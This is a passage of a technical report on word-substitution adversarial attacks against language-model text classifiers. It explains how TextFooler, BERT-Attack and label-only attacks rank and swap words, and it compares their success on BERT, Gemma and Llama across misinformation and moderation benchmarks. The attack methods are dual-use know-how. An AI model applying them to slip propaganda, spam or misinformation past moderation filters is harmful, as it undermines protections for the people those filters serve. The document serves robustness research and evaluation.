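# Word-substitution attacks on large language models used as text classifiers: transfer from encoder models and query budgets

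## How word-substitution attacks work and what transfer means

A text classifier sorts texts into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, positive and negative reviews, or propaganda and ordinary news. A word-substitution attack searches for replacement words that change the class the classifier outputs while keeping the text's meaning for a human reader. Someone whose posts are repeatedly blocked by a moderation filter could use such an attack to get past it, and a researcher could use one to test how brittle the filter is. Researchers published the best-known methods between 2018 and 2023 and tested them mostly on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

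Many text classifiers now run on the generative models behind chatbots, which are far larger than encoder models. This report covers whether word-substitution attacks developed against encoder models still work on these larger models, and how many queries they take.

Word-substitution attacks still work on large language models used as text classifiers, but how well is harder to say. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) tested misinformation classifiers and found attacks on Google's Gemma models up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. For chat models that are only given an instruction, the published figures vary widely. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) found that TextHoaxer, an attack from 2022, flipped the label of about 8% of short film-review sentences on Llama 3. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and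 colleagues (2026) found that it flipped about 90% on Llama 2. Llama 3 is the newer model, but a difference in method probably also contributes to the gap. Formento, Foo and Ng discarded every altered text that fell below a fixed similarity to the original, whereas Guo and colleagues report similarity as a separate result. Attacks take from a few dozen to several thousand queries per text, where a query is one text submitted to the classifier and one answer received.

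### What a classifier gives back

BERT is an encoder. It processes the whole text at once, so its internal representation of each word draws on the words on both sides. Google trained it to predict words hidden in ordinary prose. To turn it into a classifier, developers add a small output layer that produces one score per class, then fine-tune the whole model, which means training it further on labelled examples, such as 25,000 film reviews marked positive or negative. The result is an encoder classifier. The softmax function converts its scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. For example, it would label a review positive if the probabilities were 0.93 positive and 0.07 negative.

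Gemma, Llama and the GPT models are decoders, which process text from left to right and learn to predict what comes next. One can fine-tune a decoder on the same 25,000 labelled reviews to output a class. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion did this with the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, whereas the usual small BERT has 110 million parameters. A fine-tuned decoder takes in text and returns class probabilities, just as an encoder classifier does, so an attack written for BERT runs on it without modification.

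A prompted classifier is not trained on the task. The user asks an instruction-tuned model (one whose developer has trained it to follow requests) whether, for example, a review is positive or negative. The model answers in free text, often with one word but sometimes with a full sentence, so a script has to extract the label. Guo and colleagues, who attacked Llama 2, Vicuna and a variant of GPT-4o, limited the answers of Llama 2 and Vicuna to 15 tokens, or word pieces. They also set the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, to 0.1; Formento and colleagues set it close to zero. Without that precaution, the label could change between two queries on the same text, and a random change would be counted as an effect of the attack.

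The type of model does not determine how much information its operator reveals. A company can put BERT behind an interface that returns only a label, while anyone who runs Llama on their own machine can read the probability of every word it might have produced. *TextDecepter* (2020) pointed out that operators of older classifiers can hide the confidence scores to discourage easy attacks.

The literature sorts attacks by what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can compute directly which words drive the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries to the target model (the classifier under attack, often called the "victim"). If the answers include class probabilities, the attack is score-based, or "soft-label". If they contain only the predicted class, it is label-only, or "hard-label". Papers use these terms inconsistently.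 TextFooler, the attack described next, needs probabilities, yet TextFooler's inventors call it black-box, while Formento and colleagues class the same access as grey-box. Przybyła and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who also has a general description of the model's architecture and the training data. It therefore helps to check what each attacker could see before comparing success rates.

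### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a score-based attack that later papers routinely use as the baseline. TextFooler first works out which words matter to the classifier's prediction.

The attacker deletes one word, submits the remaining text, and notes how far the probability of the correct class has dropped. Then the word goes back in and the next one comes out. If F_Y(X) is the probability that the target model assigns to the correct class Y for text X, the importance of a word w is

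I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

In an invented example, a classifier gives "a great little film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.60 when "great" is deleted. The word's score is the drop, 0.35. If deleting a word changes the predicted class, the formula also adds the rise in the new class's probability. For example, if positive falls from 0.95 to 0.40 and negative rises from 0.05 to 0.60, the score is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, which puts the word near the top of the list. Scoring a text of n words takes n queries, before the attacker has replaced anything. The attacker then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them makes the text ungrammatical.

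The attacker starts with the most important word and looks for synonyms. TextFooler draws them from word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers so that related words lie close together. Ordinary embeddings put "good" and "bad" near each other because they appear in similar sentences, so Jin and colleagues used a set that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms. From the word's 50 nearest neighbours, they kept those whose closeness to it, measured by the cosine between the two lists of numbers, was above 0.7.

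These candidates must pass two filters. Each must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces. The sentence with the candidate in place must also meet a similarity constraint, which is a minimum similarity to the original sentence as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors. The paper's prose describes comparing the new sentence with the source text, but its pseudocode compares it with the current version, which may already contain several substitutions. Under the pseudocode, a series of small changes could each pass the check and together move the text some way from the original.

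The attacker then submits the text with each surviving candidate in turn. If any of them flip the class, the attacker chooses the one most similar to the original and ends the search. If none does, the attacker keeps the candidate that gave the correct class the lowest probability and moves on to the next word on the list. The search fails if the list runs out before the class flips.

One sentence from the paper's film-review data reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". These changes reversed the sentiment that an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, assigned to the sentence.

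To test how much the ranking matters, Jin and colleagues chose words at random while changing the same share of the text. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% with random selection and 11.5% under the full attack. On news topics, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%. Most of TextFooler's effect therefore comes from its ranking of the words, which it computes from the classifier's probabilities. An attacker who sees only labels needs a different method.

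The similarity constraint weakens the attack less. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack on the short reviews from 11.5% to 6.2%, but also made the substitutes worse. In a line comparing a film to a "south of the border melrose place", the constrained attack replaced "place" with "spot", while the unconstrained attack chose "mise".

### Candidates from a language model

TextFooler's synonym lists ignore context, so "place" has the same 50 neighbours in a film review as in a property advertisement. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept the general plan but changed the source of the candidates.

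BERT was originally trained to predict hidden words, so an unmodified copy can propose words that fit a given position in a sentence. The attacker runs the text through that copy once and takes the K most probable words at each position, without hiding the original words. Li and colleagues explain why with the sentence "I like the cat". If "cat" were hidden, "dog" would fit just as well, but when "cat" is left visible, the model tends to propose words closer to it. For rare words, which BERT splits into pieces, the attacker combines candidate pieces and keeps the combinations that the model rates as most natural.

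The ranking step changes slightly too. The attacker replaces each word with a blank marker instead of deleting it, then alters only a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked words. In most reviews, a model trained to fill gaps is about as likely to suggest "terrible" as "wonderful", so for sentiment tasks Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms.

On full-length film reviews, BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, while TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% by changing 6.1%. BERT-Attack needed 454 queries per text and TextFooler needed 1,134. The largest gap in words changed was on long fake-news articles, where BERT-Attack changed 1.1% and TextFooler 11.7%. BERT-Attack looks clearly better on these measures, but a replacement word that fits the context can still change the meaning, as in the paper's example where "highly recommend" becomes "inordinately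 recommend".

### Attacking with nothing but the label

Deleting words one at a time fails to rank them by importance when the classifier returns only a label. Removing one word from a clearly positive review nearly always leaves the label positive, so almost every word appears equally important.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, got around this by starting with a text the model already misclassifies and gradually bringing it closer to the original. A score-based attack instead starts with the original text and gradually changes it until the predicted class flips.

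In the jump, the attacker picks positions at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms, again from the 50 nearest neighbours and with the same part of speech, querying after each replacement. The attacker stops when the label flips or 30% of the words have changed. If the label has not flipped by then, the later stages have no misclassified text to improve.

If the label flips, the text probably contains many substitutions that did not contribute to the flip, and it reads badly. The attacker therefore tests each substitution by restoring the original word and querying the classifier, and rules out any restoration that brings back the correct label. The attacker then ranks the remaining restorations by how much closer each brings the text to the original and applies them in that order, stopping just before the label would become correct again.

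What remains is a shorter list of substitutions, which the attacker now tries to improve while the label stays wrong. Maheshwary and colleagues used a genetic algorithm for this. It keeps a pool of misclassified versions and produces new ones in two ways: by exchanging a single substitute for the original word or a better synonym, and by mixing two versions word by word. A new version survives if the target still misclassifies it and it is at least as similar to the original as the best version so far. This can go on for up to 100 rounds. In symbols, with S for similarity, X for the original and X* for the altered text, the problem is to

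maximise S(X, X*) subject to F(X*) ≠ F(X)

Probabilities appear nowhere in this. Similarity is the only thing the search tries to raise, and the label serves as a fence.

In an attack of this design, the random jump determines whether the attack succeeds, and the later steps only improve the quality of the result. Guo and colleagues started five label-only attacks from the same random procedure and report the same success rate for all five, 90.66% against BERT on short film reviews with 50 queries per text. The attacks differed in how much of the text they had to change. When the queries ran out, the genetic search of Maheshwary and colleagues still had 31% of the words altered, while LBA, the attack that Guo and colleagues propose, had 14%. A success rate for this family of attacks therefore mostly measures how easily a handful of random synonyms changes the target's prediction, and it is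 weak evidence of whether the altered text would pass for the original.

Both *TextDecepter* (August 2020) and Maheshwary and colleagues (December 2020) claim the first label-only attack on text classifiers, and *TextDecepter* has the earlier date. Work on label-only attacks continues with *OASIS*, which appeared in August 2026. Prompted models are one good reason to study these attacks. Formento and colleagues assume that commercial models return only generated text, which leaves an attacker with the label and whatever else the model will write.

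### Counting successes

Three numbers recur in nearly every study, and readers easily confuse them. Suppose an evaluator takes 100 texts and the target model classifies 90 of them correctly. Its clean accuracy is 90%. The attacker skips the 10 texts that are wrong already and finds a misclassified version for 60 of the other 90. Thirty texts hold out, so the accuracy under attack is 30%, counted over all 100. The attack success rate is 60 out of 90, or about 67%, because it leaves out the texts that the attacker skipped. In general,

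attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy)

A weaker target might classify 60 of 100 texts correctly before the attack causes it to misclassify 30 of those. Its accuracy under attack is again 30%, so the two targets look equally fragile by that measure, but the attack's success rate is only 50%.

The distinction between accuracy under attack and attack success rate matters more with prompted models than it did with BERT, because a model without task training often starts with lower accuracy. In experiments by Formento and colleagues, Llama 3 classified 61.6% of news items correctly before the attack, on a dataset where fine-tuned BERT gets 94.2%. The attack had a success rate of 30.7% and lowered Llama 3's accuracy to 43.1%. Much of that low final accuracy came from errors the model made without any attack.

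Studies also use different denominators. Przybyła and colleagues report a "confusion score", the share of test cases in which the target changed its decision. In the version of their test where any change counts, this includes texts the target misclassified before the attack. They also set no similarity constraint because, they argue, there is no easy way to choose a threshold that guarantees the original label still holds. They count every changed decision and score it by how similar the altered text is to the original. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of Jin and colleagues.

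The historical baseline is TextFooler against fine-tuned BERT, on 1,000 test texts per dataset. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains whole film reviews. Yelp contains customer reviews, AG's News contains short news items in four topics, and Fake News contains full articles that are genuine or fabricated. The success rates are calculated from the two accuracies with the formula above, and Jin and colleagues report the other figures.

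| Dataset | Average length (words) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

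The running text of the paper gives slightly different accuracies for Yelp, 95.6% before the attack and 6.8% after; nothing hangs on the difference.

The 16.7% of words changed on MR amounts to about three words in a 20-word sentence. The 22% changed on AG's News amounts to nine or ten words in a short news item, which is quite a lot for edits that are supposed to go unnoticed. Only human readers can settle whether such texts still deserve their original label.

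BERT was the hardest to attack of the three kinds of classifier that Jin and colleagues tested. On IMDB, their attack reduced the accuracy of the two older designs, an LSTM and a convolutional network, to 0.3% and zero respectively. They concluded that models with higher original accuracy are generally harder to attack. The Gemma result of Przybyła and colleagues is the opposite of what we would expect if that pattern had continued to larger models.

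### Method transfer and example transfer

An attack can "transfer" from BERT to a large language model in two ways. In method transfer, the attacker takes an algorithm developed on encoders and runs it against the new model with new queries. In example transfer, the attacker alters texts to fool one model and then gives the same altered texts to another.

Przybyła and colleagues give an example of an attack on a propaganda classifier. The original sentence opens with "Despite the hysteria of the left" and goes on to defend the Trump administration's firmness toward Russia. A recurrent network correctly labelled it propaganda, with 94.76% certainty. BERT-Attack tried 26 versions and found that changing "Despite" to "Given" made the network label the sentence free of propaganda, with 54.65% certainty.

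The "Given" version may not fool a second classifier, such as a fine-tuned Gemma. The opening word mattered to the recurrent network, but Gemma's output might depend mainly on "hysteria", which is still in the sentence. Even if "Despite" carried some weight with Gemma, the altered sentence only just crossed the first model's decision boundary, and a slightly different boundary could leave it classified as propaganda. In either case, example transfer would fail. The attacker could still run BERT-Attack afresh on Gemma. If Gemma does rely mainly on "hysteria", the ranking step would put that word first, and one of the replacements tried for it might well flip the label. Method transfer would then have succeeded on the same sentence and the same target.

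A substitution found on one classifier can also fool another on which the attacker could not have found it. Suppose the "Given" version fools the second classifier, but the operator returns only labels, or blocks an account after ten submissions. BERT-Attack needs probabilities to rank the words, and even with them it needed 26 tries on this sentence.

Early measurements showed that a model can resist most adversarial texts transferred from another model and still be highly vulnerable to direct attack. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to alter IMDB reviews until an LSTM misclassified them, then submitted the altered reviews to BERT. BERT classified 87.9% of them correctly, so only about one in eight transferred. When they ran TextFooler directly on BERT, the attack succeeded on about 85% of the reviews that BERT had originally classified correctly.

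The two senses of transfer also suit different attackers. Method transfer requires repeated queries to the target, while example transfer can rely on a surrogate, a model that the attacker controls and can query freely in place of the target. Przybyła and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the target's training data can train a surrogate and query it as often as needed. *Q-FAKER* (2025), by contrast, assumes an attacker who sees neither the target's training data nor any of its outputs. This attacker uses a surrogate trained on different data to produce a single altered sentence, which gets one try on the target.

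## Attacks designed for encoders, run against fine-tuned decoder models

Przybyła and colleagues ran eight existing attacks against BERT and two sizes of Gemma to test whether the attacks also work on fine-tuned decoders. With unlimited queries, BERT-Attack reversed between 55% and 100% of the larger Gemma's correct misinformation flags, depending on the task, and between 62% and 95% of BERT's. The existing attacks therefore work on fine-tuned decoders, but it is much less clear whether these models are easier or harder to fool than BERT.

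### The BODEGA benchmark

BODEGA, a test framework by Przybyła and colleagues, covers four kinds of misinformation. In each, the classifier has to decide whether a text is credible.

In the hyperpartisan news task, the classifier labels a whole article based on its style. For the training and test labels, journalists assessed the political bias of each outlet, and every article from a hyperpartisan outlet is labelled non-credible. The propaganda task uses single sentences from news articles. A sentence is labelled non-credible if it overlaps with a passage in which annotators found one of 14 propaganda techniques, such as flag-waving.

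In the fact-checking task, the input is a claim plus sentences from Wikipedia, and the classifier decides whether the sentences support or refute the claim. One test item pairs a passage about David Bowie's worldwide record sales with the claim that he only sold records in Jamaica. In the rumour task, the input is a Twitter thread, including the replies. All the test threads are about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, while the training threads are about other events.

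Each task has about 400 texts for the attacks. The training sets are much less even, from 8,694 rumour threads to 172,763 claims.

Five of the eight attacks are word-substitution attacks: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS, Genetic and SememePSO. PWWS takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, while Genetic and SememePSO keep a pool of altered texts and improve it over many rounds. BAE resembles BERT-Attack but can also insert words. DeepWordBug misspells words, and SCPN paraphrases the whole text. All except SCPN use the target's probabilities. Przybyła and colleagues ran the attacks with their default settings, except that they switched off BERT-Attack's handling of rare words because it was too slow on long documents.

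The smallest target is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network with about a million parameters, trained from scratch. The others are BERT, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B. The paper describes the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, but one of its tables lists 340 million, the size of BERT-large. The Gemma models were fine-tuned with QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing and freezing the original weights and training only a small set of added ones.

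Gemma is larger than BERT but was little more accurate. On fact-checking, BERT had an F-score of 0.94 and both Gemma models had 0.97. The F-score combines the share of non-credible texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On rumours, BERT scored 0.75 and Gemma 7B scored 0.72.

Przybyła and colleagues ran every attack in two settings. In the untargeted setting, any changed decision counts as a success. In the targeted setting, the attacker starts only from non-credible texts that the target model classified correctly and tries to make the model classify them as credible. This is closer to what someone evading a moderation filter wants. Because the model classified all of these texts correctly before the attack, the confusion score (the share of decisions that changed) is an ordinary attack success rate for the non-credible class.

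### What the BODEGA score measures

An attack that replaces an article with gibberish may well change the classifier's decision, but nobody would want to publish the result. Przybyła and colleagues therefore multiply three numbers for each text:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the attack changed the classifier's decision and 0 otherwise. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 1. For longer texts, BODEGA pairs the sentences of the two versions and averages the ratings. To calculate character similarity, BODEGA divides the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracts the result from 1.

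When BERT-Attack changed "Despite" to "Given" in the propaganda sentence, the decision changed, so confusion is 1. The substitution takes six character edits in a 131-character sentence, which gives a character similarity of 1 − 6/131, or about 0.95. If the BLEURT score for the pair were 0.70, a typical value for this task, the sentence would score 1 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 0.67. If the attack failed on the next sentence, it would score 0, and the average over the two would be about 0.33.

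A one-word change scored only 0.67, so scores on this scale can be well below success rates. On fact-checking, BERT-Attack's targeted score against Gemma 7B is 0.52, although it flipped the labels of 80% of the texts. On rumours, it flipped all of them but scored only 0.44, because BLEURT gives low ratings to Twitter threads in which an attack has replaced words. Przybyła and colleagues advise caution about the similarity ratings on this task. One can compare scores for two targets on the same task, but differences between tasks mostly reflect how BLEURT rates different kinds of text.

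Multiplying attack success by similarity correctly penalizes SCPN, the paraphrasing attack, for changing the text too much. In the targeted setting on hyperpartisan news, SCPN changed BERT's decision on 95% of the articles, but its semantic similarity was 0.09 and its character similarity was 0.02, so its score rounds to zero.

### BERT against Gemma, by best attack

Przybyła and colleagues summarise the results by taking the highest score that any of the eight attacks reached. Higher means more vulnerable.

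| Task | Setting | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | Untargeted | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Hyperpartisan news | Targeted | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | Untargeted | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Propaganda | Targeted | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | Untargeted | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Fact-checking | Targeted | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
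| Rumours | Untargeted | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Rumours | Targeted | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The BiLSTM is the most vulnerable in every row. Przybyła and colleagues conclude from the targeted results that BERT is the most robust of the three pretrained models on every task except hyperpartisan news, and those results support the conclusion. The widely quoted figure of 27% also comes from the targeted results. It is the gap between 0.41 for BERT and 0.52 for Gemma 7B on fact-checking, the largest gap in BERT's favour between the two. On hyperpartisan news, the gap is larger and favours Gemma 7B, with 0.31 against 0.57 for BERT.

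The untargeted results support the conclusion less well. On propaganda, Gemma 7B is now the most robust of the three, at 0.44 against 0.50 for BERT. On rumours, BERT's lead over Gemma 7B shrinks to 0.01. Fact-checking is therefore the only task on which BERT is clearly more robust than both Gemma models in both settings.

Some of the gaps in the targeted setting are also small given how few texts they are based on. About 29% of the sentences in the propaganda data contain propaganda, so the targeted setting has at most about 120 sentences, and fewer after excluding those the target model missed. A handful of sentences could produce the difference between 0.50 and 0.53. The fact-checking gap is more reliable. About 200 of the test claims are refuted ones, and BERT-Attack flipped 62% of them on BERT and 80% on Gemma 7B. That 18-point gap is about four times the sampling error expected for that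 many claims.

Reporting the best attack for each target makes sense for a defender, since a real attacker could also try several and keep what works. But neighbouring cells in the table can then describe different attacks. On rumours in the targeted setting, BERT's 0.39 comes from DeepWordBug, which misspells words. The best word-substitution result there was 0.35 against BERT, 0.41 against Gemma 2B and 0.44 against Gemma 7B. BERT's advantage on this task is therefore larger for word substitution alone than it appears in the summary.

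The query counts listed with the best scores are even easier to misread, because they can come from different attacks. On rumours in the untargeted setting, the summary lists 4,425 queries per text for BERT, from Genetic, and 703 for Gemma 2B, from BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack needed a similar number on BERT, 774. In the targeted setting, the summary lists Genetic's 1,108 queries for Gemma 2B on rumours, although BERT-Attack reached the same score, 0.41, with only 259. BODEGA sets no limit on queries, unlike some later experiments on the same Gemma targets, so these counts are the number of queries each attack used before it stopped.

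### BERT against Gemma, attack by attack

The table below, taken from the full results, compares the three models under each attack. It gives the attack success rate in the targeted setting, in percent, in the order BERT / Gemma 2B / Gemma 7B. The first five attacks substitute words, and DeepWordBug is included for contrast.

| Attack | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
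| BERT-Attack | 95 / 95 / 55 | 79 / 85 / 78 | 62 / 76 / 80 | 69 / 93 / 100 |
| TextFooler | 85 / 89 / 40 | 77 / 66 / 65 | 49 / 38 / 40 | 70 / 86 / 90 |
| PWWS | 64 / 97 / 40 | 72 / 73 / 71 | 47 / 33 / 37 | 75 / 89 / 88 |
| Genetic | 71 / 93 / 42 | 84 / 86 / 85 | 63 / 50 / 58 | 79 / 90 / 93 |
| SememePSO | 12 / 66 / 14 | 53 / 57 / 62 | 37 / 33 / 35 | 57 / 53 / 58 |
| DeepWordBug | 20 / 34 / 5 | 64 / 38 / 29 | 27 / 8 / 3 | 56 / 35 / 31 |

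On fact-checking, BERT-Attack is the only word-substitution attack that succeeds more often on the two Gemma models than on BERT, and the other four succeed less often on both. TextFooler's success rate falls from 49% on BERT to about 40% on Gemma, so anyone who had tested only TextFooler would have concluded that moving to Gemma makes a fact-checking classifier safer. The 27% figure therefore depends on one attack on one task.

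On rumours, by contrast, four of the five word-substitution attacks succeed more often on both Gemma models than on BERT, so the greater vulnerability here doesn't depend on the choice of attack. BERT-Attack flipped every rumour that Gemma 7B had caught, but only 52% of its decisions over the whole test set. The threads that the targeted setting leaves out, most of them genuine news, must have been much harder to flip. Gemma 7B therefore seems easier to flip from "rumour" to "not a rumour" than the reverse, which is the worse weakness for moderation.

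The four tasks and five word-substitution attacks give 20 comparisons between BERT and Gemma 7B. In the targeted setting, the attack succeeded more often on BERT in 11 of them, close to an even split. In the untargeted setting, the attack changed BERT's decision more often than Gemma's in 17. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that classifiers built on newer large models are "usually more vulnerable than their predecessors". That describes the strongest attack in the targeted setting reasonably well, but it is too strong as a summary of how the old methods transfer.

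The Gemma models have a fairly consistent advantage over BERT only against misspellings, and the exception is Gemma 2B on hyperpartisan news. DeepWordBug, which misspells important words so that the target model doesn't recognise them, flipped 27% of BERT's fact-checking decisions and 3% of Gemma 7B's. On propaganda, it flipped 64% of BERT's decisions and 29% of Gemma 7B's. Perhaps this is because Gemma was trained on far more text, which included more typos.

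Przybyła and colleagues say that their results don't explain why BERT-Attack in particular gains on Gemma in fact-checking. Some of its successes may not be classifier errors. BERT-Attack can swap a year or a name, as it did when it changed a film's date from 1986 to 1987, and this can turn a supported claim into a refuted one. A more accurate classifier would correctly change its answer, and BODEGA would count that as a successful attack. This explanation would fit the untargeted results better than the targeted ones, because a random swap rarely turns a refuted claim into a supported one.

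### A second comparison, on bias and hate speech

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, compared ten models, from BERT to Gemma 2B and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter decoder from Microsoft. They report that larger models are more resilient. This claim concerns something different from the BODEGA result, although the two seem to conflict.

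Transfer learning means training a model on one task before fine-tuning it on another, and is unrelated to the transfer of attacks between models. Turbal and colleagues used three datasets for detecting gender bias, political bias and hate speech. They fine-tuned each model on 600 examples of one task, either directly or after first training it on 12,000 examples of another. They then attacked both versions and measured how much the extra stage had raised the attack success rate.

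The extra training stage usually raised the attacks' success rate. The rate rose in 92% of the comparisons for the standard BERT and in all of them for RoBERTa, a retrained relative of BERT, but in 58% for Gemma 2B and 42% for Phi-2. "Resilience" here means a smaller increase from the extra stage, so a resilient model can still be easier to attack. On political bias, the average success rate against Gemma 2B fell from 68% to 59% with the extra stage, while the rate against BERT rose from 47% to 52%. Gemma 2B therefore counts as more resilient, although it was easier to attack both with and without the extra stage.

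Turbal and colleagues also measure increases relative to the starting rate, which makes a rise from a low base look large. Their largest increase, about 82%, is for the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 decoder, where attack success rose from 16% to 30%. In the same test, success against Gemma 2B rose from 36% to 52%, a bigger rise in percentage points but a relative increase of only 43%.

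The plain success rates better show whether attacks designed for encoders work on decoders. The table gives TextFooler's success rate on models fine-tuned on each task without the extra stage.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Gender bias | Political bias | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 110M | 61.8% | 58.0% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 125M | 68.2% | 45.3% | 49.5% |
| BERT-large | Encoder | 340M | 63.5% | 62.1% | 57.4% |
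| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 355M | 73.8% | 43.1% | 42.0% |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | 117M | 63.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 medium | Decoder | 345M | 66.1% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2 large | Decoder | 762M | 66.7% | 54.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Decoder | 1.5B | 72.4% | 65.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2B | Decoder | 2B | 78.8% | 82.4% | 52.9% |
| Phi-2 | Decoder | 2.7B | 72.9% | 75.2% | 44.4% |

TextFooler works on all ten. It succeeded more often against the three largest models than against BERT on gender bias and political bias, but less often on hate speech. The highest success rate in the table is 82%, against Gemma 2B on political bias.

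Model size has no consistent effect on attack success within the families. From BERT to BERT-large, success rises on all three datasets in the paper's table, although the paper's text reports that it falls with size in this family. From RoBERTa to RoBERTa-large, success rises on one dataset and falls on two, and it goes up and down across the first three sizes of GPT-2.

Turbal and colleagues also ran A2T, a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients to rank words by how sensitive the model's error is to each one. A2T did worse than TextFooler on every model and dataset. Against Gemma 2B, it succeeded on 32% to 53% of the texts.

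This study and BODEGA both ran TextFooler against BERT and Gemma 2B, so the two models can be compared under the same attack on seven tasks. TextFooler succeeded more often on Gemma 2B in four of them (hyperpartisan news, rumours, gender bias and political bias) and more often on BERT in the other three. The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable because the designs differ in several ways. BODEGA's targeted setting attacks only non-credible texts, while Turbal and colleagues attacked both classes. Their classifiers also learned the target task from 600 examples, whereas BODEGA's had at least 8,694. Each study still compares the two models under its own conditions, and together the results don't show that either model is generally more vulnerable to TextFooler.

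Turbal and colleagues did not run BERT-Attack, the method behind the 27% in BODEGA. Their results therefore can't confirm or contradict that figure.

### Does size help?

The effect of model size is easier to see within one model family, because BERT and Gemma also differ in everything else that changed between 2018 and 2024.

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested word substitution on fine-tuned models from two decoder families, OPT and Llama, and on fine-tuned T5 models, which have both an encoder and a decoder. The models had between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. The white-box attack computes the direction in which a small shift in the text's embeddings would raise the model's error fastest. It then looks for a similar word that moves the text as far as possible in that direction, swaps it in, and repeats.

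Larger OPT models were generally more robust, but not consistently enough to choose between two sizes on that basis. On full-length film reviews, the attacks' success rate against OPT fell fairly steadily, from 23% at 125 million parameters to 15% at 13 billion. The rate against Llama was slightly lower, at 13% to 14%. On short film reviews, the rate against OPT fell from 16% to 10% at 6.7 billion parameters, then jumped to 19% at 13 billion. On news topics, it rose slightly up to 1.3 billion parameters, then fell.

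The rates of 10% to 30% are lower than the 85% that TextFooler achieved against BERT on full-length film reviews, probably because the attack was different rather than because the target models were more robust. A2T also relies on gradients, and it was weaker than TextFooler on all ten models that Turbal and colleagues tested, including the encoders. Yang and colleagues tested no encoder-only models, so their attack has no BERT baseline in the same experiment.

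The largest study of model size is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned decoders from two families as classifiers, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), training each model on 20,000 examples per task. Pythia is well suited to comparing sizes because its developers trained every size on the same data. For the classification results, Howe and colleagues report the median of at least three training runs.

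Their attacks add a string of 10 or 25 tokens, usually nonsense, to the end of the text instead of replacing words. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose the tokens. The original review or email stays intact, so its correct label is less in doubt than after word substitution. But a model might learn to ignore nonsense at the end and still misclassify a text when a word is replaced with a well-chosen synonym, so the results are only indirect evidence about word substitution.

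On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, the success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On a task that asks which of two words is longer, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging whether a response is harmful, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't reliably make a classifier more robust. The BODEGA results are consistent with this, since Gemma 7B was much harder to fool than Gemma 2B on hyperpartisan news but about as easy to fool on the other three tasks.

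Larger models took more computation to attack, because every attack has to run the target many times and each run of a larger model takes more computation. This matters more to an attacker who pays for the hardware, as in a white-box attack, than to someone who sends queries to a company's filter, since the company pays for that computation.

Model size helped more after Howe and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds successfully attacked texts to the training data with their correct labels. On several tasks, five rounds of this cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same rate. The protection carried over to a weaker attack that also adds text at the end, but not reliably to one that puts the tokens at the beginning. If moving the tokens can defeat the training, one shouldn't expect it to protect against synonym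 substitution, though Howe and colleagues didn't test that.

### What the comparisons say about architecture

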